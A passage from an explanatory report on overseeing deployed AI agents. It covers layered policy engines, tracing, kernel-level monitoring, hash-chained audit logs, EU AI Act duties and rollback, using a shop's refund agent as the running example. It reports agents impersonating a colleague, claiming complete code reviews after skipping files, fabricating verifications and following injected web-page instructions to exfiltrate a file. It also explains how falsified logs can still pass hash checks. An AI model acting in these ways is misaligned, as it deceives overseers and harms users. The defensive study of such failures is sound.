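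Díaz and colleagues conclude that neither fixed rules nor model judgement is enough alone. Google combines them in two layers. The first is a deterministic policy engine outside the model, which might block any purchase above $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The second uses models to resist attacks and judge context, through adversarial training, guard models and predictions about where a plan will lead. The fixed layer limits the damage when the models are wrong, as happened when OpenShell rejected a policy that NVIDIA's AI reviewer had approved. Within those limits, the models handle cases that the rules can't tell apart.

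Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* reports that in August 2026 Google also recommended automated tests to confirm that the fixed safeguards still work after the prompt or model changes.

It isn't always obvious which layer a control belongs to. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard deny" rules against actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which its classifier is not supposed to approve even if the user asks. But the classifier still has to judge whether an action is forbidden, and it can be wrong. Engineers at Nuro deny recursive deletes in their settings, and Claude Code applies such permission rules before it consults the classifier.

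The shop could use a learned guard to read the ticket and the order record and judge whether the customer is owed $80 for the kettle. Fixed code would still require a person to approve any refund that takes the total refunded on an order above $100. If both the agent and the guard accepted a customer's invented story, the shop could lose up to $100 on that order without anyone approving it.

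## Watching what agents do

Rules, access limits and judges are meant to stop a bad action before it happens. Engineers who run large online services assume that some faults will get past every check, because nobody can foresee all the ways many interacting programs may fail. They record what their systems do in enough detail to investigate problems they did not predict, and try to find and fix those problems quickly. They call the ability to investigate a system in this way observability.

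Red Hat, which sells software for running agents, argues for observability with a story about one night. An agent opened 43 duplicate tickets, charged $4,000 to the wrong account, and told a customer that the refund window was 90 days when it was 30, so its owner later had to honour a $280 return on day 47. Red Hat comments, "Every failure was detectable. No one was watching any of them." It does not name the company, so the story may be only an illustration. Someone writing rules could also have foreseen some of these failures, since a limit on repeated calls would have stopped most of the tickets. The case for observability is stronger for failures that nobody has thought of a rule for yet.

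### Traces and spans

A span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It holds a name, start and end times, a status, other descriptive fields, and the ID of the span that started it. These IDs link the spans of a run into a tree, called a trace. Engineers developed tracing for services in which one request passes through many programs. Google described its tracing system, Dapper, in 2010.

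OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such records that many monitoring products can read. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the things agents do, so that a company can search the records of agents built with different software in the same way. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole runs, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the model and tool calls inside them:

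| Span | Operation | Usual fields | Fields the operator must switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | A request to an agent | Agent name and version, conversation identifier, token counts | Instructions and messages |
| `chat` | A call to the model | Model name, token counts | Instructions and messages |
| `execute_tool` | A tool call | Tool name, call identifier, type of error | Arguments and result |

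OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. The monthly summaries in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* mention no stable release up to October.

Field names can change between versions. Greptime (2026) lists a version that replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells older recording tools to keep their existing names unless the operator opts in to the new ones, so two agents in one company may report the same fact under different names. A saved search for one name would miss the other agent's records without producing an error.

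### Three refunds in a trace

Suppose the payment service accepts each of the support agent's three $90 refunds but replies only that it has received the request. The agent sees no confirmation that the money has gone out, so it asks again:

```
10:02:00  invoke_agent support-agent                     ok
10:02:01    chat                                         ok
10:02:04    execute_tool look_up_order  order 7731       ok
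10:02:05    chat                                         ok
10:02:08    execute_tool issue_refund   order 7731  $90  ok
10:02:09    chat                                         ok
10:02:12    execute_tool issue_refund   order 7731  $90  ok
10:02:13    chat                                         ok
10:02:16    execute_tool issue_refund   order 7731  $90  ok
10:02:17    chat                                         ok
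```

Every span ends in "ok" and every refund is below $100. To find the problem, the shop has to add up the refunds on each order:

```
SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS refunds, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM spans
WHERE tool_name = 'issue_refund'
  AND start_time > now() - interval '1 day'
GROUP BY order_id
HAVING SUM(amount) > 100
```

The query returns order 7731, with three refunds totaling $270. It groups spans by order because the repeated refunds might come from separate runs. It also includes calls that ended in an error. In Red Hat's story, the first call created a ticket but the reply timed out, so a search limited to successful calls could have missed the duplicates.

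This query would not work with OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out tool arguments such as the order number and the amount. The shop would see only that one run issued three refunds, which could also happen when a customer returns three separate orders. It could fix this by adding the order number and the amount as custom fields, without recording the rest of the conversation.

Somebody has to think of each query, as with a rule, but the shop can run a new query on traces it has already recorded. Once it has found the repeated refunds, it can search last month's traces for any run that called the same tool three times with the same arguments, and find repeated emails as well.

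### Records from outside the harness

A harness records the operations it carries out itself. If a coding agent runs a script, the harness may record only that one command finished normally, not which programs the script started or which files they opened. Ordinary system monitoring records those programs and files but not the request that led to them.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a system that combines the two kinds of record without changing the agent's code. Like ActPlane, it uses eBPF in the Linux kernel. It works in four steps:

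1. A probe on the machine's encryption library copies the agent's messages to and from the model in readable form.
2. Other probes record kernel events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection. They follow the agent's process and everything it starts, and discard the rest.
3. AgentSight links model replies to kernel events. It uses the tree of processes to find programs that the agent started, looks for events shortly after a reply (within 100 to 500 milliseconds), and matches file names, addresses and commands in the reply with those in the events.
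4. A second language model reads the linked record and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

In one test, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. In two other tests, AgentSight found an agent repeating a failed search and a team of six coding agents delayed by locked files. These demonstrations don't measure how often AgentSight detects problems or raises false alarms on ordinary work. AgentSight slowed three tasks by between 0.4% and 4.9%.

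Unrelated events can fall within the same half second, so a match on timing alone is weak evidence that a reply caused an event. The process tree is more reliable evidence that a program came from the agent, but it doesn't show which reply led to it.

Kernel records would be less useful for monitoring the shop's support agent, because the refund happens on the payment provider's computers and the shop's kernel records only a network connection. The provider's list of refunds is a better outside record. The shop could compare the list with its traces every night to find any refund that appears in only one of them. An auditor may still want protection against later changes to the traces, since the shop controls them.

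### Measures over many runs, and alerts

A trace describes one run, but some problems appear only across many runs. The shop could track the share of tickets that end in a refund, the number of tool calls per run, and the cost of each agent. Red Hat recommends recording costs by agent, workflow and team, so that an unusual charge shows up before the invoice arrives.

An alert is a rule that notifies somebody when such a measure crosses a threshold. Alerts on averages can be slow to detect a change. Suppose the shop handles 200 tickets a day and normally refunds 5% of them, until a model update raises the rate to 8%. Expected refunds rise from 10 a day to 16. But if tickets are independent, 16 or more refunds will occur by chance on about 4% of ordinary days. An alert set at 16 would therefore raise a false alarm about once every three weeks, and it would still miss the change on nearly half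 the days after the update. Over a week, the expected totals are 70 before the update and 112 after it, and chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

An alert on a single run can flag a problem much sooner. Red Hat argues that the duplicate tickets should have triggered an alert after the third retry. The shop could run its refund query after every refund instead of waiting for a daily report.

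Alerts should also cover missing records. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry points out. The shop can tell which by comparing the number of tickets the agent closed with the number of traces that arrived.

### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry's recording tools leave out instructions, messages and tool arguments by default, partly because this content can be large. Each call to the model usually includes the conversation so far, so a full record stores the early messages repeatedly. If each of 40 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation has 40,000 tokens, but the 40 `chat` spans together hold 820,000. OpenTelemetry suggests that busy production systems store the content elsewhere and put only a reference in the span.

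Many operators save space by keeping only a sample of traces. If the shop kept a random 10%, it would have a 90% chance of losing the trace of any particular bad run. It would do better to wait until each run ends before deciding whether to keep its trace, and to keep every trace that contains a refund.

Separate storage also helps with privacy. A support ticket may contain a customer's address or medical reasons for a return, which engineers who maintain the monitoring system don't need to read. If the shop leaves that text in the ticket system, the existing access limits and deletion dates can still apply.

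More data does not always help an operator understand a failure. *The Signal in the Storm* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, warns that growing volumes of records can make teams falsely feel in control while they still struggle to find out what broke. For the shop, two extra fields on each refund span would be more useful than the full text of every conversation.

### What a successful call and a stated reason leave out

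A successful status means only that the software completed the request. All three $90 refunds succeeded, although the customer was owed only one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer example, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. The software accepted both the new name and the message, and the agent spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

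Red Hat therefore treats evaluation, or checking whether an output was right, as a separate task from tracing. It proposes having a second model compare the agent's answers with the company's policy documents. That model might have caught the false 90-day refund window, but like any learned guard, it would also make errors. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents noticed an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

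Traces can also include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Red Hat calls this the model's "internal reasoning", but a trace contains only the text the model produced, not the calculations behind it, and the text may omit things that affected those calculations. If the support agent writes that it is repeating the refund because the customer sounds upset, the missing confirmation may still have been the main cause. The shop could test this by running the same ticket many times on a test system, with and without the confirmation, and comparing how often the agent repeats the refund.

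Agents can also misreport their own actions. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. This is a good reason to check an agent's account against the recorded calls, though it is only indirect evidence about reasoning because it concerns what the agents did, not why.

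### What 95 failed runs showed

Wang and colleagues then asked where errors enter a run and whether anything in the record could have exposed them. Their final sample had 88 runs from Who&When and seven from MAD, both public collections. Who&When contains 184 failed attempts at research questions by two multi-agent systems. Human annotators labeled the mistake that caused each failure. The MAD runs came from programming and other tasks.

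A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude annotated each run. It read the whole record, identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, and filled in 38 fields, citing a specific step or line for each event. Wang and colleagues first tried the annotation instructions on 20 runs and revised them where the categories did not fit.

In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were bad decisions made despite adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have looked something up.

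In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). There was a response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

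The choice of runs explains some of this. If agents completely fix a fault, the run will often succeed and so never enter a collection of failures. Wang and colleagues did find some successful repairs. In 11 runs, they placed the fault later than the human label did, usually because the agents had corrected the labelled mistake and then failed for another reason. The study also has no successful runs for comparison, so it cannot show how many false alarms an alert on every apparent contradiction would cause.

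Claude also judged which types of control would have detected each fault and reached the affected state:

| Control | Most direct control, of 95 runs | Would have reached the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 11 | 74% |
| Goal, limits and permissions fixed at the start | 17 | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 17 | 43% |
| Rule for stalled runs and stopping | 14 | 40% |
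| Provenance for stored facts | 20 | 38% |
| Human review | 0 | 33% |
| Policy checked during the run | 3 | 32% |
| Tests | 8 | 21% |
| Rules for coordinating agents | 4 | 19% |
| Separating trusted from untrusted information | 1 | 4% |
| Saving and restoring state | 0 | 1% |

The low figures for policy and for separating information are weak evidence about a support desk. In 92 of the runs, the agents took no action on a shared or outside system, so a rule had no payments or outgoing customer data to check.

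Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. That is far more than the 1% in the table, presumably because the table counts only controls that would also have detected the fault, and a snapshot detects nothing. In another 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it after being restored.

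No person has checked the annotations, and no one reran the tasks to test Claude's judgments about whether each control would have worked. The 74% for an independent judge may be especially optimistic, because Claude knew that every run had failed. A judge working during the run would not know that, and the agents had often ignored the same evidence. The fault locations have somewhat better support, since Claude came within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs.

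In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter ended a call by the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An operator who looked only at the final answer would have blamed an agent for it. These counts come from a simple text search and do not depend on Claude's judgement.

### Does seeing a fault lead to stopping it?

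Red Hat says that an engineer with traces would have noticed the ticket loop within minutes. Wang and colleagues found that Magentic-One's loop detector often worked, but agents often failed to correct themselves after a warning, and their new plans kept the belief that had caused the loop. No engineer was watching those runs, so the study doesn't show how well a person would have done.

People also need time to respond. If the support agent wrongly paid a $90 refund every minute, an alert took five minutes to arrive, and an engineer took another 15 to revoke the payment key, the shop would lose about $1,800. The three refunds in the trace above took eight seconds, so no engineer could have intervened before the third.

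The shop could connect the alert to the payment gateway, so that a second refund on an order suspends further refunds on that order until a person reviews it. The agent would then pay out $180 instead of $270. The cap described earlier would do better, because it would hold the second refund too. The automatic alert is more useful for patterns that the shop cannot yet turn into a precise rule, such as an unusual number of refunds in an hour, though it would sometimes delay customers on a busy day.

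Engineers and automatic responses can't help much when an agent's first action does all the damage. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, an alert a second later can prevent another email, but the stranger already has the list.

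## Records that outsiders can check

When an agent causes harm, the company that runs it often holds the only detailed records of what happened. Its engineers can use them to find the fault. Insurers, regulators and customers who dispute a charge have more reason to doubt them, because the company may benefit if an entry is missing or altered. Auditors and regulators therefore want records that outsiders can check without trusting the company.

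The same need applies to every control. The shop may say that a person approves each refund above $100, but unless the decisions left evidence, an outsider can't tell whether the rule was working or somebody had switched it off for a week.

An ordinary trace is weak evidence for this purpose. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, accept that an agent can produce useful operational data by recording itself, but argue that a third party needs a record kept independently of the agent, so that nobody can later deny what it contains. The shop's trace may explain why the agent repeated a refund, but if a customer says that the money never arrived, the trace provides only the shop's own account.

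### Claims that records can settle

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what a company's claim about its agent must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The shop could instead claim that, throughout March, a person approved every refund that brought the total refunded on an order above $100, as version 7 of its refund policy requires. The evidence would be the approval log and the payment provider's list of refunds.

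A single refund with no approval in the log contradicts the claim that every refund in March was approved, provided the log is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every refund that month. If the records neither support nor contradict the claim, the auditor reports that it is undecidable and names the missing record.

Zhao works through a company's claim that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions held no matching approval. The policy required an approval on that server, so the claim fails. For another email, the company had lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the auditor can't tell whether an approval existed. Zhao invented these records for teaching, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often it would settle a real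 dispute.

Such an audit covers an agent's actions, while an audit of the developer examines how the company trains and tests its models and who is responsible for the risks. A model can pay a wrong refund even if its developer has excellent procedures, and a month of correct refunds is poor evidence about the developer's procedures.

### What a record should contain

For a $105 refund, a usable record would have these fields:

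| Field | Example | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Person served | Ana, who runs the support desk | Login service |
| Agent acting | Support agent, release 12 | Login service |
| Authority delegated | Refunds on Ana's behalf until 18:00 | Permission server |
| Policy version | Refund policy, version 7 | Policy engine |
| Proposed action | Refund $105 on order 8140 | Gateway |
| Verdict | Ask a person; Ben approved at 10:06 | Policy engine and approval service |
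| Effect | $105 paid at 10:07 | Payment provider |

In an audit record, as in a trace, the proposed action is of little use without its arguments. Zhao points out that a current draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, requires agents' audit records to include the requested action but does not require details such as an email's recipient.

The verdict and the effect need separate entries because an approved payment can still fail. Kühlewind and Birkholz want outside services to record each request as they received it, without relying on the agent's account of it. In the shop's case, only the payment provider is outside the company. Having different teams run the other services makes it harder for one person to falsify all the records, but won't satisfy someone who distrusts the whole company.

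The first two fields are easy to confuse. IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* warns that many agents reuse a person's login token, which can make people liable for actions they never approved. If the support agent uses Ana's token, the log will show that Ana paid the refund. If it uses only an account of its own, the log will omit Ana. IBM's solution, which Biometric Update describes, is to record the person as the subject and the agent as the actor:

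```
subject:  ana
actor:    support-agent
```

The software vendor Diagrid notes that an existing standard for exchanging login tokens supports this. The token keeps the person as its subject and names the agent in a field called `act`. The shop can then limit the agent to what Ana may do and still see that software made the request. The two names don't prove that Ana knew about this refund, so the approval needs its own entry.

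### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length. With a good function, such as SHA-256, even a small change to the data gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

```
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)
```

Here `rᵢ` is the record, `i` is its number, `H` is the hash function and `‖` means joining the data. The audit log in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, uses this formula with SHA-256 as `H`. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents, published in 1991.

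A toy hash makes the arithmetic visible. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the order number and the amount, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from zero, and this version leaves out the record number:

| Record | Order | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8102 | $80 | 7 × 0 + 8102 + 80 = 8182 | 182 |
| 2 | 8117 | $180 | 7 × 182 + 8117 + 180 = 9571 | 571 |
| 3 | 8130 | $40 | 7 × 571 + 8130 + 40 = 12167 | 167 |

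Suppose the $180 refund went out without approval, and somebody at the shop changes the record to $80 to hide it. The hash of the second record should now be 471, but the log still has 571. If the forger corrects that hash, the third record's hash no longer matches, because a previous hash of 471 gives 467 and the log has 167.

The forger can then replace 167 with 467, which makes the whole chain consistent again. An outsider who had already received the value 167 would notice the change, so someone else must hold the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* suggests storing it where nobody can overwrite it, or in a transparency log, a public list that accepts only additions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that any log under the operator's own control may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

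If the shop sends out its latest hash only at midnight, it can rewrite the day's records before then without being detected. It could instead send a hash after every refund above $100 and leave the other records until midnight.

The toy hash would be useless in practice because a refund of $1,180 on the second order also gives 571. With SHA-256, a forger has no known practical way to find a different record that gives the same hash.

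### False entries with valid hashes

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness pays $180 but records $80, the false entry still gets a valid hash. The chain also can't reveal a refund that the harness never recorded, and an action that no control point detected may leave no entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and limits its guarantees to the events that reach it.

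*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a coding harness called aider. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then made aider omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This follows from how hashing works, so a better model would not change the result.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its record lacked tool calls the model had made. The harness had rejected the replies containing those calls, for example because it accepts only one call at a time, and it saved neither the replies nor the rejections. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator using the record to find out what the model had attempted would get the wrong answer.

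Careful reading is not much help in detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked people and models to spot the changes. The human panel identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The model that best told them apart identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals.

Comparing the harness's record with a second one worked far better. Dai and colleagues used a separate program to log the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that started, and the files that changed. An item found only in this outside log is missing from the harness's record, and an item found only in the harness's record may be invented. They fixed their comparison rules before 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records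 as containing invented material.

An earlier test shows that the rules need adjusting for each type of log. The comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, until the researchers added exceptions for text that the harnesses themselves legitimately write. All the tests used coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes.

The researchers ran the second log themselves, so an outsider would have to trust them. They checked it against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched exactly. The payment provider could likewise supply its own records of the shop's refunds. Few companies seem to build such checks into their agent software. Dai and colleagues had a model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software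 that wrote it. A model from another company also found none.

Zhao proves that some independent record is necessary. The shop's logs for March could be identical whether every refund followed the policy or the agent also made an unapproved refund that it never logged. An auditor who sees only the logs must reach the same verdict in both cases, so a verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signing the logs doesn't help, because the signatures would be identical too.

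Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design, which uses several independent records, fails if an outside service refuses to record what it did or if everyone who keeps a record colludes.

### Replaying a decision

To check whether the shop's gateway applied the policy correctly to the $105 refund, an auditor can load version 7 of the policy, enter the recorded request and the order's earlier refunds, and run the policy engine again. Because the engine is deterministic, it should again return "ask a person". Any other verdict means the engine was faulty or the record is wrong.

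An auditor can replay a whole run in a similar way, by feeding the model's saved replies and the tools' saved results to the same version of the harness. No model runs during the replay, so it follows the original path. The real tools must stay disconnected, or the replay would pay the refunds a second time.

If the model runs again on the same ticket, the agent may take another path and never request $105. That would not make the original record false. Many new runs could show how often the agent requests too much, but only the saved record can show what it did in the original run. Dai and colleagues similarly note that their agents' runs vary, but that anyone can repeat the examination of the saved records.

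A replay also reproduces any error in the record. If the log shows no refunds on an order when the shop had already refunded $60, the engine will allow another $60, just as it did in the original run.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and oversight for high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products covered by Annex I and AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. An agent that ranks applicants would normally qualify as high-risk, but a shop's refund agent probably would not.

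The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. The text adopted in 2024 contains four relevant articles:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
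| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties were to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. An amendment in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

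The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention tampering or copies held outside the company, so outsiders might still have to trust the operator even if a log satisfies its wording. As Zhao notes, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

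Logs are poor evidence of the understanding that Article 14 is meant to support. An entry can show that Ben clicked "approve" but not that he read the request. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and those approvals would have looked valid in a log.

The six-month minimum may also be too short for the operator's own needs. If a customer sues the shop a year after a refund, the shop will need records that the Act did not require it to keep for that long.

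### Standards for agent logs

By late September 2026, standards bodies had several drafts but no finished standard specifically for agent logs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which covers event logging in AI systems generally, had reached the final-draft stage. ISO says it sets out common capabilities and requirements, and a model for the information to record. The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Both are intended to support Article 12 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

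The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST asked for comments on how to secure agents and on a paper about their identity, with deadlines in March and April. Two related NIST drafts from the summer cover evaluating AI systems and documenting datasets and models. The documentation draft leaves whole AI systems to future work, so it has no set place to record an approval step or an agent's policy.

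The IETF has the most specific proposals. A working group's draft on agent identity requires audit records to reveal tampering, but leaves each operator to write the policy that an auditor would check. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format with hash chains and optional signatures. Kühlewind and Birkholz outline separate records for conversations, actions, delegated authority and changes in permission. The last two proposals are individual submissions with no formal standing, and such drafts expire after six months unless renewed. A company that needs logs now would do better to record the right facts in a format it can convert later than to wait for one of these drafts to become the standard.

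### Privacy and cost

Detailed audit records can reveal information about customers as well as agents. Records that nobody can alter are also hard to reconcile with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose sending outsiders only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere. An outsider cannot read the conversation from the hash, but can use it to confirm that the text is unchanged if it is later disclosed.

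Hashing does not hide short or predictable data. Anyone with the hash of a phone number could try every possible number until one matched. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before hashing it and keeping that value secret. Even then, the time of each entry in a public log reveals that something happened. If an identifier follows a request through several companies, they could also use it to combine their records of one customer. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where the services don't need to link their records.

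To allow deletion, *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and calculates each record's hash from a digest (also a hash) of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the digest and the decision. An auditor can still verify the chain and see in the log that the shop approved a refund, but can no longer check the customer's original complaint. The shop therefore shouldn't delete the complaint while a dispute is open.

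A second record also costs money to store and compare. The outside log in Dai and colleagues' GPT-5.5 tests needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but in practice it took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. That difference would noticeably raise storage costs for a company with thousands of agents, especially if it had to keep everything for years.

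Operators can reduce the cost by keeping independent evidence only for actions with serious consequences. The shop doesn't need an outsider to confirm every order lookup. For refunds, the main extra work is investigating differences between the payment provider's list and the shop's log. Emails are harder because a mail provider may keep delivery records for only a short time, so the shop would have to arrange longer storage before a dispute arises.

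## Undoing what an agent has done

An accurate record can prove that the support agent paid a wrong refund, but it doesn't bring the money back. Engineers who expect some errors to get past every check plan the recovery before they deploy an agent. Vanlightly's 2025 essay *Remediation* lists questions a developer should answer beforehand, such as what harm the agent could do with its tools, which of its actions are reversible, and who should repair the damage.

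On this view, how much an agent may do alone should depend on how well people can reverse its mistakes. The shop could let the agent change a ticket's category without approval, since staff can change it back in seconds. It would be stricter about emails to customers, even if the agent rarely gets them wrong. *MemTX* (2026), a system for agent memory, similarly lets reversible tools run freely but blocks a refund while the agent's conclusion that the customer is eligible is still provisional.

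*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It finds more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and calls rollback the rarest capability. This suggests that few people have worked out how to restore an agent's memory and permissions along with the data, though it doesn't mean that companies lack database backups.

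### Which effects can be reversed

*Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip. The airline refunds a held seat in full, the hotel charges a fee for cancelling, and nobody can recall the confirmation email. The shop's agent has the same three kinds of effect:

| Kind of effect | What the agent does | What recovery can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Marks an order as lost | Put the old status back |
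| Compensable | Refunds $60 | Ask the customer to pay it back |
| Irreversible | Emails a customer | Send a correction |

An agent's action can become harder to reverse as time passes. A shop can cancel an order for a replacement kettle until the kettle ships, but after that the customer has to return it. Undoing an action therefore depends on somebody noticing the error soon enough, and it does little for leaked secrets.

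### What a trusted state includes

Restoring the database alone can leave the fault in place. If the agent saved a false note in its memory, it will read the note again and repeat the damage. Ding and colleagues include memories, permissions, credentials, open commitments and audit records in an agent's lasting state. They warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, such as a summary, and that a stored credential can keep working long after the user meant it to expire.

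A trusted state for the shop's agent would cover:

- **Data:** orders, tickets and the shop's own list of refunds.
- **Memory:** notes and summaries that the agent carries from one ticket to the next.
- **Credentials:** keys, permissions and approvals, including a record of which single-use approvals the agent has already used.
- **Configuration:** the agent's instructions, tools, model version and policy version.

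Somebody also has to check that all of it is free of the fault. The newest snapshot may not be, because the shop may have taken it after the fault entered.

Restoring an agent to a trusted state doesn't undo its effects on outside systems. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but almost none of those runs had affected an outside system. Once the shop's agent has paid a refund, the shop also needs a list of payments and emails that the restore doesn't erase.

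### The order of recovery

Recovery has seven steps:

1. Stop the agent, so that the damage stops growing.
2. Revoke its access, in case another copy is still running or a call is waiting in a queue.
3. Find where the fault entered, using the traces and the audit log.
4. Restore data, memory, credentials and configuration to a trusted state from before that point.
5. Compensate for the effects that restoring cannot reach.
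6. Verify the result against outside records, and test whether the same input still causes the fault.
7. Resume, with narrower access at first.

Finding the fault comes before restoring because the fault's date determines how far back to go. If the shop restores yesterday's copy and the false note dates from last week, the agent will restart with the note still in its memory.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds rollback into the policy engine. The engine can allow, deny, pause, modify or defer an action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, or roll back an effect that has already taken place. One component makes the decision, and separate controls for the network, identities, machines and data carry it out. An action goes ahead only if every applicable control confirms that it has done its part.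 The same rule would suit the last step of a recovery. The shop should keep the agent stopped until the login service confirms that the old keys no longer work, even if the database is already clean. Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine but has not tested the whole architecture with a live agent.

### Snapshots and durable execution

If the shop copies its order database at 02:00 and the agent damages the database at 09:05, restoring the copy also discards seven hours of genuine orders. A journal lists every change, so staff can restore the copy and then reapply the good changes. Vanlightly also recommends keeping old versions of data, using logs that accept only additions, and making read-only backups. The shop has to set these up before anything goes wrong and keep them out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete both the database and its backups may leave nothing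 to restore.

Durable execution deals with a more ordinary failure, in which the agent's process crashes partway through a task. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, by Diagrid's technology chief, describes a ten-step sales workflow that fails at step nine. Starting again would mean repeating the eight successful steps and paying for their model calls again. With durable execution, the harness saves the result of each step as it finishes, so after a crash it can load those results and continue from step nine.

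Resuming from saved results lets an agent recover from an interruption, but it doesn't correct bad decisions. If the agent wrongly concluded at step three that a parcel was lost, the resumed run will rely on the same wrong conclusion.

Resuming from saved results can also repeat a refund. If the process crashes in the short gap after the payment service has paid the refund but before the harness has saved the result, the resumed run has no record of the payment and sends the request again. Payment services guard against this by accepting a unique reference with each request and paying each reference only once.

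### When a restored agent pays twice

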